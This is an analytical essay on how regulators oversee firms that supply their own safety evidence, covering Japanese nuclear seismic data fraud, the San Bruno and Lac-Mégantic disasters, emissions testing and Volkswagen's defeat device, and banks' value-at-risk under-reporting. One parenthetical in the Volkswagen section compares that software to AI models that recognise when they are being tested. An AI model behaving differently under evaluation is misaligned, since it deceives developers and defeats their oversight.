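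The NRA has been much more cautious about changing its own methods. In January Yamanaka said the NRA did not plan to look for similar fraud at other plants, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric's Data Fraud Undermines Japan's Nuclear Energy Policy* (2026). The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, had demanded a comprehensive review of past screenings. The NRA said in its annual account that it would consider improving the review process. But it declined to run its own analyses as a cross-check when the Communist legislator Kotaro Tatsumi asked it to in November, according to his party's newspaper in *Regulator should run its own analysis* (2026).

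A regulator that recalculates everything needs far more specialists, and operators may take less care if they expect it to find their mistakes. But a few surprise recalculations would have been enough at Hamaoka. JNES had done such cross-checks for NISA, and its specialists now work for the NRA.

In an earlier case, in 2020, the NRA's reviewers noticed that Japan Atomic Power had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from its Tsuruga plant, where a fault might run under a reactor. They could see the changes because they had the earlier versions, and in 2024 they rejected the plant's application over the fault. The NRA's present method lets reviewers compare documents that a company has submitted. To detect the problem at Hamaoka, they would have needed either the thousands of waves that Chubu never submitted or waves they had produced themselves. No evidence has emerged that other operators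 chose their waves in the same way, but passing the NRA's review is weak evidence that they did not, because Hamaoka's estimate had passed that stage too.

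## Auditing the firm's management system instead of the hazard: pipelines and railways

Pipeline and railway regulators in North America seldom examine individual risk estimates, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator reviewed the earthquake estimate that Chubu Electric had rigged. The North American regulators require each company to find and rank its own hazards under a documented system, then audit whether the company has followed it. Canadian railways must have a safety management system (SMS). Operators of American gas transmission lines, the large high-pressure pipes that supply cities, must have an integrity management programme.

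According to the NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015), the United States had about 298,000 miles of onshore gas transmission lines and 475 state and federal pipeline inspectors. Most of the pipe is underground, so inspectors mainly read the operators' records.

### How a ranking decides which pipes get inspected

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal regulator, has required integrity management since 2004. An operator first works out where an explosion could hurt many people by drawing a circle around each point on the line. The circle's radius in feet is 0.69 times the pipe's diameter in inches times the square root of its maximum pressure in pounds per square inch (psi), which gives 414 feet for a 30-inch pipe at 400 psi. If the circle contains at least 20 occupied buildings, or a gathering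 place such as a school, that stretch is a "high consequence area".

The programme covers only these areas, which contain about 7% of the mileage, so a mistake in identifying them can exclude a dangerous pipe. A line that ruptured near Palm City, Florida, in 2009 was outside its operator's programme because the operator had not counted a nearby high school.

The operator then lists the threats to each covered segment, such as corrosion, faulty welds, digging by outsiders and earth movement. It ranks the segments by combining the likelihood of a failure with its consequences. Many operators score each threat and add up the scores, using weights they have chosen. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes a failure would be equally harmful in each case.

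| Segment | Digging (weight 40%) | Corrosion (30%) | Earth movement (20%) | Design and materials (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly welded pipe, recorded as seamless | 30 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| The same pipe, recorded correctly | 30 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 43 |
| Sound pipe beside a building site | 70 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 51 |

With these weights, the operator would inspect the sound pipe first even if its records were perfect. That order makes sense if digging causes most of the operator's failures, but not if bad welds do. An auditor can therefore judge the ranking only by comparing the weights with the operator's history of leaks and ruptures.

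The ranking determined when operators first inspected each segment. They had to finish the riskiest half by December 2007 and the rest by December 2012. The list of threats determines how they inspect a segment. They can send a sensor through the pipe, or fill it with water at well above its working pressure to see if it bursts. In a third method, direct assessment, they survey the pipe from above ground for signs of corrosion, then dig at selected points. Direct assessment is not designed to find a bad seam weld, so an operator that believes its pipe has no seam can choose this method and never check for a seam.

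### San Bruno: a pipe with the wrong description

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch pipe owned by the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) burst in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to PHMSA, traced the rupture to a poorly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956. The seam had a visible flaw that grew over the years, and the pipe burst when badly planned electrical work raised the pressure in the line.

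PG&E's database listed this segment as seamless until the day of the accident. Seamless pipe that wide was probably not sold in the United States in 1956, so an engineer who knew the history of pipe-making might have questioned the entry on sight. The error made the segment look safer in PG&E's ranking of about 20,000 segments, and so did the weights used in the ranking. A companion letter to the company, also titled *Safety Recommendation* (2011), explains that PG&E's programme understated the threats from corrosion and manufacturing and overstated those from digging and earth movement.

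PG&E used direct assessment to inspect the line for external corrosion. A correct record might not have changed that choice of method, because PG&E already knew of cracked seams elsewhere on the same line and had classified such defects as stable. The federal rule allowed this classification as long as the pressure did not exceed its highest level in the previous five years. PG&E raised the pressure to 400 pounds per square inch in 2003 and again in 2008, which kept the five-year maximum at 400. A PG&E director acknowledged at the NTSB's hearing that this let the company keep using direct assessment alone. A PHMSA official testified that the rule was never meant to help operators avoid an inspection.

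The legal pressure limit did not prevent the rupture either. Since 1970, federal rules have required a water test of new lines, which for this line would have meant testing at 600 pounds per square inch. Older lines were exempt, and their operators could set the limit at the highest pressure recorded in the previous five years. This line's limit of 400 was set this way, and the pipe burst at about 386. The NTSB concluded that a test would probably have exposed the defect.

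PHMSA shares the blame for the idea that old defects are stable. Its own 2007 report had concluded that manufacturing defects were stable in pipes that had passed a test at 1.25 times their maximum pressure, and that untested pipes were the difficult case. The rule still let operators assume that defects were stable in both tested and untested pipes.

California's utilities regulator audited PG&E's programme in 2005, with PHMSA's help, and again in 2010. The NTSB found that the auditors missed nearly all of these faults, although many should have been easy to detect. The only item on data quality in PHMSA's checklist was for inspectors to verify that the operator had checked its own data. A state engineer testified that the auditors spot-checked the database and confirmed that PG&E used cautious values where information was missing. The San Bruno segment's entry had no missing information,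 but it was wrong.

The 2005 audit did find one real gap. PG&E had no process for deciding where to install valves that close automatically or by remote control. PG&E responded with a memo claiming that such valves would do little for safety because most of the damage from a rupture occurs in the first 30 seconds. The state regulator apparently never evaluated the memo. At San Bruno, PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the gas, and the fire kept firefighters out of the area.

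In *Integrity Management*, a 2012 filing, PG&E argued that direct assessment was a proper choice for the line and that the alleged faults in its ranking were reasonable differences between experts. This is a fair point about the weights used in the ranking, because the rules set no correct values, but it is a poor defence of the inspection method, which PG&E chose on the basis of a false record and after learning of other bad seams on the same line.

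### Lac-Mégantic: a safety system on paper

Canada has required its federal railways to have an SMS since 2001. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) wrote one in 2002, but Transport Canada, the federal transport department, did not audit it until 2010. On the night of 5 July 2013, an MMA engineer working alone parked a train of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He set seven hand brakes but tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves. After a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut down its engine, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure.

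The train ran downhill for about seven miles, and 63 tank cars derailed in the town at up to 65 miles an hour. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation R14-05*. Transport Canada already knew of recurring problems at MMA, but its inspectors dealt with them one at a time. The railway should have found their common causes through its SMS, but the SMS barely functioned. Wendy Tadros, who chaired the safety board, said the department had focused on whether railways had an SMS, "not how they were using it" (Carrier Management, 2014).

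MMA's own risk assessment had supported its switch to one-person crews. Under the rules, the railway had to assess the risk and notify Transport Canada, but it did not need the department's approval. The assessment did not properly examine what could go wrong when a tired person had to secure a train alone at the end of a shift. Investigators could not establish that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

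Another estimate came from the oil's shippers, who had put the oil in the least dangerous of the three classes for flammable liquids. Tests after the accident showed that it belonged in the middle class. The rules allowed the same tank cars for both classes, so the correct label would not have required stronger cars. But a railway that ranks its hazards using its customers' paperwork will repeat the customers' mistakes, and an audit of the railway's procedures won't reveal them.

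### Does this kind of oversight work?

Canada's Auditor General examined Transport Canada's oversight of all federal railways, not only MMA. Testifying to the House of Commons about his 2013 report, he said that the department had done only 26% of the audits it had planned over three years, and that those it did were too narrow. The department had set the planned number itself, and he judged in the report that even this number was too low.

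A later Auditor General, Karen Hogan, followed up in February 2021. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* found that Transport Canada had increased its inspections and improved its checks on whether railways fixed the problems it found. But the department had still not assessed whether the railways' SMSs were effective, although many reports over 14 years had recommended it. It had also not assessed whether its own oversight made railways safer, according to the Office's *Transport Canada slow to improve oversight of rail safety* (2021). In 2022 the Transportation Safety Board kept safety management on its Watchlist, its list of the most serious safety problems in Canadian transport.

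In a 2015 study, the NTSB found that significant incidents on American pipelines averaged 0.13 a year per 1,000 miles in the decade before integrity management began and 0.19 in the decade after. The programme may not have caused the increase. The rate had been rising before 2004 and then levelled off, and higher prices may have pushed more incidents over the cost threshold for counting as significant.

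The study also found that covered pipes, which are those in high consequence areas, made up 7% of the mileage but had 11% of the reported incidents from 2010 to 2013. This comparison is biased against the programme, because more people dig near pipes in populated places, and a rupture there destroys more property and so is more likely to be reportable.

Inspections are best at preventing failures caused by corrosion or by faulty pipe and welds, so it is fairer to count only those. The NTSB credited the programme with keeping them rare. Its figures show five in four years on covered pipes and 95 on all other pipes, which is about a quarter fewer per mile on covered pipes. But at the other pipes' rate, covered pipes would have had about seven such failures, and the difference between five and seven could easily be chance.

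### A bad idea or bad execution?

Defenders of these regimes reply that the idea is sound but regulators in Canada and California failed to carry it out. Most official critics seem to accept this. The safety board asked Transport Canada to audit SMSs more often and in more depth, not to abandon them. Michael Ferguson, the Auditor General in 2013, confirmed to a parliamentary committee that he had examined whether Transport Canada managed the system effectively, not whether SMS was good or bad (openparliament.ca).

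This reply fits Lac-Mégantic well. Transport Canada had evidence of MMA's problems and a duty to audit its SMS, but did too little to act on the evidence or carry out the duty. The reply is less convincing for San Bruno, where auditors came twice and used the official checklist the second time, because more audits of the same kind would probably have missed the bad pipe too.

California and federal officials told the NTSB that integrity management is inherently difficult to oversee because there is no fixed standard to measure an operator against. A better checklist would therefore probably not have solved the auditors' problem, since they have to judge whether the operator's technical reasoning is good enough. That takes much of the expertise that agencies hoped to do without when they left the analysis to the firm.

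Regulators could test which of the two explanations is right by grading each company's management system and counting its accidents over the following years. If the companies with good grades had clearly fewer accidents, the idea of auditing management systems would be sound and regulators should do more audits. If thorough audits still produced grades that did not predict accidents, the idea itself would be at fault. After the 2021 report, Transport Canada began building a database of its SMS audit findings, which could supply the grades.

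Disasters are too rare to settle the question quickly, but physical checks could help. A pipeline regulator could have operators dig up a random sample of pipe and count how often the database was wrong. A railway regulator could test the brakes on parked trains without warning and compare the results with the railway's own.

### What changed

Within three weeks of the accident, Transport Canada banned one-person crews on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods and stopped railways from leaving such trains unattended on a main track. These were Canada's quickest reforms, and they did not rely on SMSs. An inspector can check both rules by looking at a train. New SMS regulations followed in April 2015. They require each railway to name an executive accountable for its SMS, and they specify in more detail when the railway must assess a risk. Transport Canada also committed to auditing every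 part of every railway's SMS, though the 2021 findings show that it could complete audits without learning whether the systems worked.

In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute published a voluntary safety management standard for pipelines in 2015. PG&E's *2025 Gas Safety Plan* (2025) states that the company complies with it. This claim is weak evidence of safety unless auditors compare the company's records with its pipes, which PG&E's auditors failed to do before the San Bruno explosion.

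Prosecutors had more success against PG&E than against MMA's employees. In 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of obstructing the NTSB's investigation and of five violations of pipeline safety law in how it identified threats and chose inspections. The court fined it $3 million, the maximum, which was far less than the $1.6 billion penalty that California's utilities regulator had imposed a year earlier. In Canada, a jury acquitted three MMA employees of criminal negligence in January 2018. The railway had gone bankrupt soon after the accident.

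The reform that best fits the failure at San Bruno requires operators to prove the strength of their pipes, by testing or other means. In June 2011 California ordered its gas companies to pressure-test or replace transmission lines that had operated under the old exemption. About 180,000 miles of American gas transmission lines predate the 1970 test requirement, and the NTSB wanted PHMSA to end the exemption for all of them. PHMSA's rule, issued in 2019, covers mainly lines in populated areas. Operators must confirm the pressure limits of those lines by testing, replacement or another approved method, and keep records that an outsider can verify. They may no longer treat manufacturing defects as stable in a pipe that has never passed a test at 1.25 times its maximum pressure. The rule gave them until 2035, 25 years after the explosion, to finish confirming the limits.

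## Tests run by the manufacturer: vehicle emissions in the laboratory and on the road

An authority can measure a car's emissions before the car goes on sale, whereas it has no direct way to measure a pipeline's safety. European countries do this through type approval, in which a national authority approves a vehicle model after tests on a few sample vehicles. Until 2017, however, the carmaker controlled most of what went into the test.

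The carmaker first chose which country would approve its model, since approval from any of the EU's 28 national authorities allowed it to be sold throughout the union. The European Commission's *Additional analysis to complement the impact assessment* (2016) shows that Luxembourg, which made no cars, issued 19% of the approvals granted between 2004 and 2009. Germany made a third of the EU's vehicles and issued 23%. The Commission could not tell whether companies went to Luxembourg because it was lenient or because it had the capacity to handle the work.

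The carmaker also chose and paid the technical service, the organisation that carried out or witnessed the test. A European Parliament inquiry found that most testing took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, and that they could rehearse a test many times before inviting the technical service to the final one, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). It also found that the authorities and technical services did only the minimum checks the law required, and that fees from this work were a significant part of their income. Officials from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg testified to the inquiry. None of their agencies had checked how cars performed outside the official test, according to *See, hear, speak no evil*, a briefing by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment.

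### What the rules allowed

The test, the New European Driving Cycle, lasted 20 minutes and took place on rollers. The rollers had to resist the wheels as much as air and road would, so the carmaker first measured that resistance, called the road load, by letting a car coast on a track. Hyundai and Kia got this measurement wrong in the United States. With a low road load, the engine does less work throughout the test.

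European carmakers could legally lower the road load by choosing the tyres, pumping them up and adjusting the brakes so that they did not drag. In the laboratory, they could start with a full battery and disable the alternator, so that the engine used no fuel on charging. They could test a light version of the car with the engine warm and the air conditioning off, and drive at the lower limit of the permitted speed range. They could then declare a figure about 4% below the measured one.

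Each choice has a small effect, but the effects multiply. The following example is for a car that would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometre if the laboratory tested it in the condition in which an ordinary buyer receives it. The percentages are invented, except for the one in the last step.

| Permitted choice | Reduction | Result (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 140 |
| Favourable tyres, tyre pressure and brakes when measuring the road load | 8% | 129 |
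| Lightest version of the car | 3% | 125 |
| Warm engine and laboratory | 2% | 122 |
| Full battery, alternator disabled | 3% | 119 |
| Favourable gear changes and speeds | 2% | 116 |
| Declared figure below the measured one | 4% | 112 |

The unprepared car emits 25% more than the declared figure. If air conditioning, hills and traffic add another 10% on the road, it emits 154 grams, or 38% more than declared.

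### How far official figures drifted from the road

By the mid-2010s, the measured gap was about as large as in this example. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers mostly from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official CO2 figures with fuel consumption on the road. It calculated the gap as the difference between the two, divided by the official figure. The estimated gap for all new cars rose from about 8% in 2001 to 40% in 2016, and was 39% in 2017. The table gives the study's yearly averages based on a German website where drivers record their fuel purchases. The gaps in the table are calculated from the rounded averages.

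| Year | Official (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over these years, but emissions on the road fell by only 10%. The gap between the two grew faster after the EU set binding CO2 targets for carmakers in 2009. Many governments also taxed cars by their official emissions, and eleven of them lost an estimated €10 billion in revenue in 2016 because the figures were too low. Carmakers that declared realistic figures were at a disadvantage, since their competitors could meet the same targets more cheaply.

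The full study used 15 data sources, including fuel cards, company fleets, magazine tests and drivers' own records, covering about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. None is a random sample of European driving. People who log every tank of fuel may drive unusually carefully, company-car drivers often don't pay for their fuel, and some of the magazines tested only a few dozen cars a year. These biases affect the estimated size of the gap more than its growth, because a website's users would have had to drive more wastefully every year to produce the trend. The German website's figures matched those from a household survey designed to represent the German population.

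The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that the cars or their test preparation had changed, rather than how people drove. Some of the change was technical. For example, systems that stop the engine at traffic lights save more fuel in the test than on the road. But Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to road-load values and another that attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory. If the two estimates don't overlap, all other causes account for less than a fifth of the gap.

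Most of these practices were legal, so a carmaker could have told the authority about its tyre pressures and full battery and still received the certificate.

### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Volkswagen could not have disclosed what it did. Both American and European law ban defeat devices, which reduce the effect of a car's emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen's device concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that includes the lung irritant nitrogen dioxide. The engine software monitored the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers the wheels spin while the steering wheel stays still, and the speed follows a published schedule. When the readings fitted that pattern, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back. (AI models that can recognise a test pose a similar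 problem for their developers.)

The ICCT exposed the device by accident. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment, expecting them to be cleaner than European ones because American limits were stricter. According to the results, published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator found that their emissions remained too high. The company admitted installing the device in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

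Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide, about 8.5 million of them in the EU. The European Commission cites estimates that their emissions were 4 to 20 times the limit.

European officials had known since 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory, because the Commission's research centre had measured it. They could reasonably have attributed the difference to an unrealistic laboratory test. When eight countries retested diesel cars after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, some by more than ten times.

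For many of those models, the carmaker's conduct fell between legal test preparation and fraud like Volkswagen's. EU law let software reduce the emission controls where this was necessary to protect the engine, and several carmakers used the exception to clean the exhaust fully only in mild weather. The rule was vaguely worded, so carmakers could argue for years that this was permitted. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen software that cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15°C and 33°C was a defeat device. It rejected the engine-protection defence for any device that would operate for most of the year.

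### Retests and penalties in the United States

American carmakers test their own vehicles with no outside witness, so the United States supervises the original test less than Europe did. It checks more afterwards, because the EPA retests some models chosen at random and others that look risky. A retest can reveal a false road load, as it did with Hyundai and Kia. But it could not reveal Volkswagen's software, which would detect a test in the EPA's laboratory as readily as one in the company's own.

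The financial consequences differed much more between the United States and the EU. In the United States, Volkswagen paid $1.45 billion in civil penalties and $2.8 billion in criminal fines, or more than $7,000 for each affected car. It also had to fund pollution reduction and electric charging, and repair the cars or take them off the road. By February 2019, no EU country had penalised a manufacturer under type-approval law, according to the European Court of Auditors. Germany had used other laws to collect €1 billion from Volkswagen and €800 million from its subsidiary Audi, together about €210 for each affected car in the EU. The Dutch consumer authority fined Volkswagen €450,000, the most that Dutch law allowed.

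American law already allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car when Volkswagen installed the software, so the threat of a large penalty was not enough to deter the company. Its engineers presumably thought nobody would measure the cars' emissions on the road.

In a press release reposted by Brave New Europe as *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, the ICCT's Uwe Tietge credits independent testing of cars already in use for the slower growth of the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption in the United States. He adds that the fuel figures Americans see are very accurate on average. This is partly because the EPA's formula for the window sticker adjusts laboratory results to allow for real driving. Europe could have used a similar formula without testing more cars.

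### Certification tests in Japan

Japanese carmakers also run many of the tests for their own approvals. In 2023 a whistleblower revealed that Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, had rigged side-impact tests. In December an outside panel reported 174 more irregularities, the earliest from 1989, and found problems in 64 models. In some crash tests, engineers had used a timer to set off the airbags instead of the car's own sensor. Daihatsu stopped shipping cars, and the transport ministry revoked its approval of three models. The panel blamed extremely tight development schedules.

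The ministry then told 85 companies to search their own records. In June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha reported improper tests. Toyota said that some of its tests had been harsher than the rules required, including one in which it hit a car from behind with a heavier trolley than the standard one. This may be true, but the ministry could not compare the results with the standard. Most of these cases concerned crash safety, noise or engine power, but like Europe's emissions cases, they happened because the authorities had seldom repeated the tests.

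### A new laboratory test and a test on the road

The EU was already working on better tests before the scandal, and the scandal sped up their adoption. A new laboratory cycle, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP), applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. It lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers 23 kilometres instead of 11, reaches higher speeds and accounts for optional equipment.

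The new test cycle brought official CO2 figures closer to emissions on the road. According to *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the German drivers' records show that cars registered in 2018 emitted 30% more CO2 than their official figure under the old cycle, but only about 8% more than their official figure under the new one.

Carmakers soon had a reason to overstate CO2 emissions instead. The EU planned to set later targets as percentage cuts from a starting point based on the new test, so higher declared emissions would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission examined 114 vehicles and found that the declared values were on average 4.5% higher than the measured ones, and up to 15% higher. It therefore decided to calculate the starting point from the measured values.

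For NOx, the main reform was a test on public roads with portable equipment, which all new cars have had to pass since September 2019. Software can't recognise this test as easily as a laboratory test, because the route and traffic vary. The road limit for diesels was at first 168 milligrams per kilometre, about twice the laboratory limit of 80 and looser than the 128 the Commission had proposed. By November 2018, 463 diesel types had met this limit, a large improvement on earlier generations of diesel, which had averaged about 450 and 800 on the road. But the test excludes temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving, so a manufacturer could still design a car to be clean only under the conditions the test covers.

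Since September 2020 each country has also had to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year, and at least a fifth of the tests must cover emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands would have to run at least three emissions tests a year. The Commission's research centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA's recent average. The Commission can now order recalls. It can also fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, but only if national authorities have not already fined them.

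### Fuel meters in every car

Since 2021, new cars have had to carry on-board meters that record their total fuel use and distance over their lifetime, so a carmaker can't improve the result by preparing a sample car. The carmakers' association ACEA had dismissed the ICCT's data from drivers as "not fully representative" and called the on-board meters the only official source, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. But when Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars, the gap between official and real-world fuel use for petrol and diesel cars was five to seven percentage points larger than the one drivers had reported.

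| Gap between official and on-road CO2, by year of registration | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol, including ordinary hybrids | 17.8% | 18.2% | 19.4% |
| Diesel, including ordinary hybrids | 17.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Plug-in hybrids | 265% | 323% | 401% |

The 2023 figures are the least certain because they cover only 13% of the petrol and diesel cars registered that year and 16% of the plug-in hybrids. Manufacturers mostly collect the readings when a car comes in for service, so newer cars are underrepresented, and cars that transmit their readings wirelessly tend to be expensive models. National inspectors have also collected readings since 2023, but the EU has not published them. All the published readings therefore come from the manufacturers, and comparing them with the inspectors' readings would be an easy check.

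Although the gaps for petrol and diesel cars are small, those cars have improved little on the road. Between 2018 and 2023, the official average emissions of all new cars fell by 28% and the estimated on-road average by 15%. Nearly all of the on-road reduction came from people buying electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and the on-road average by 1%.

### Why plug-in hybrids are so far off

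A plug-in hybrid has a battery that owners can charge from the mains and an engine that takes over when the battery runs down. Its official emissions figure depends on the utility factor, which is the assumed share of driving done in battery mode. The calculation weights emissions in battery mode by this share and emissions with an empty battery by the remaining share, then adds the two.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car emits nothing in battery mode and 170 grams per kilometre otherwise. If the rules assume that owners drive 85% of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 25.5 grams per kilometre. If owners drive only 20% on the battery, the car emits 136 grams per kilometre, more than five times as much. This error comes from the assumed share of battery driving, so it would occur even if both laboratory measurements were accurate.

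The EU wrote this assumption into the rules, so carmakers could benefit from it without manipulating anything. The Commission, quoted in CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier*, attributes the gap to people charging the cars and driving them on electricity less often than the rules assumed. The rules also assume more electric driving for cars with a longer electric range, so the larger batteries that manufacturers have fitted lower the official figure even if owners charge no more often. From cars registered in 2021 to those registered in 2023, the average electric range rose by 25% while emissions on the road rose by 5%, according to T&E's *Real-world CO₂ emissions of PHEVs are, on average, five times the official*.

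The newest figures are worse. T&E reports in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* that 220,000 plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24. Conventional cars averaged 169, so the plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. T&E campaigns for fully electric cars, but the readings come from the European Environment Agency, and Díaz and colleagues found the same trend in earlier years.

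The EU has begun correcting the utility factor, the assumed share of electric driving. It lowered the factor for new models from 2025, and a second reduction is due to start in 2027. ACEA wants to cancel the second reduction, and the EU's governments and Parliament were due to take up the revision of the CO2 rules in October and November 2026. The Commission must also propose a way to adjust each manufacturer's CO2 performance from 2030 if the gap keeps growing. Díaz and colleagues think the meter data would allow this adjustment as early as 2027. The adjustment would remove much of the benefit manufacturers get from an official figure that understates emissions, whether the understatement came from the test, the car or the formula.

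## Banks' own risk models and measured under-reporting

Regulators can test a bank's risk estimates far more often than a pipeline operator's. A bank that trades shares and bonds estimates each day how much it might lose, and by the next evening it knows whether it lost more. That gives about 250 comparisons a year. Loans take longer to go bad, but a large bank makes thousands of them. Several banks often lend to the same company, so researchers can compare their estimates of the same risk. Regulators can learn little from these comparisons about the chance of a crash large enough to bankrupt the bank, because such crashes are rare.

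A bank's own risk estimates help determine how much capital it must have. Capital is the shareholders' money in the bank, as opposed to money it has borrowed, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks generally prefer to have less of it because borrowing is cheaper. The Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main financial centres, sets international capital standards that countries write into their own law. It has let banks use their own models for trading risk since the late 1990s, and it extended this to loans in Basel II, published in 2004.

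### How the daily estimate sets the capital

For trading, banks have mainly reported value at risk, the loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's 99% value at risk is $10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100, or about 2.5 days a year. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Supervisors backtest the model by comparing the number of exceptions with the expected number. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an American bank must count its exceptions every quarter over the preceding 250 business days.

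The capital requirement was the bank's average reported value at risk, scaled up to a ten-day loss, times a multiplier that depended on the number of exceptions. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes three zones, based on exceptions in the past year. A bank with up to four was in the green zone and had a multiplier of 3. A bank with five to nine was in the yellow zone, where the multiplier rose in steps and the bank had to convince its supervisor that the model was sound. A bank with ten or more was in the red zone and had a multiplier of 4. In extreme cases the supervisor could also suspend the model and make the bank use a standard formula that required more capital.

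Even a perfectly accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year, so a supervisor can't infer from a yellow-zone result that a bank has under-reported.

### When under-reporting pays

A bank gains by under-reporting if:

*cost of capital today × capital saved today > chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty later*

The table applies this to a bank whose true value at risk is 100 and whose daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution. It leaves out the ten-day scaling, which would change every amount in the same proportion, and rounds the expected number of exceptions to the nearest whole number to select the multiplier.

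| Value at risk reported | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Capital at first (multiplier of 3) | Multiplier after a year | Capital after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 270 | 3.4 | 306 |
| 80 | 7.8 | 240 | 3.75 | 300 |
| 70 | 12.9 | 210 | 4 | 280 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 150 | 4 | 200 |

The multiplier corrects small understatements fairly well. A bank that reports 80 needs 60 less capital than an honest bank at first, but the same amount after a year. But the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions, so a bank that reports less than 75 needs less capital than an honest one even at the top multiplier. The bank that reports 70 has about five times as many exceptions as it should and still needs only 280.

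The top multiplier also makes it expensive for a bank to start reporting honestly. If the bank that reported 70 switched to reporting 100, it would need 400 in capital until the old exceptions dropped out of the 250-day count. Compared with reporting honestly in both years, under-reporting in the first year only would lower its required capital by 90 that year and raise it by 100 the next. The bank would still gain if capital cost it over 11% more in the first year than in the second. That is plausible for a bank in trouble, which might have to sell new shares just after their price has collapsed.

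So the multiplier alone can't deter a bank that is willing to keep reporting 70. The supervisor's questions and the threat of suspending the model have to deter it. But a supervisor may hesitate to suspend the model, because that would raise the bank's capital requirement when the bank is already short of capital. Sizova (2021) studied 19 banks in *Banks' Next Top Model* and concluded that the penalties gave them only weak incentives to improve their models. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture trading risk better, American banks reported lower risk and had more exceptions.

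### More exceptions when capital is short

Begley and colleagues collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions (days when losses exceeded the model's estimate) a quarter, close to the 0.63 that accurate models would produce. But the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The models were too cautious in calm years and far too optimistic during the financial crisis.

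Banks also had more exceptions when their equity (shareholders' capital as a share of assets) was low. A bank whose equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, an increase of more than twice the overall average. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank understated its value at risk by about 20%.

Greater risk-taking by weak banks would not explain this. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100. The study also controlled for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all banks in a given quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a market-wide crash can explain the result. But a bank's model could get worse just as its capital fell. In 2008, for example, a bank might have lost capital on mortgage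 securities and then lost more on them than its model had predicted, without anyone trying to mislead the supervisor.

The researchers used the boundary between the green and yellow zones to separate the incentive to under-report from bad modelling. A bank already likely to end up in the yellow zone has less to lose from another exception than one that can still avoid it, but the two banks' models should be about equally good. The study compared banks that had two or three exceptions over the previous three quarters with banks that had four to seven. The first group averaged 0.50 exceptions in the next quarter, and the second averaged 2.48.

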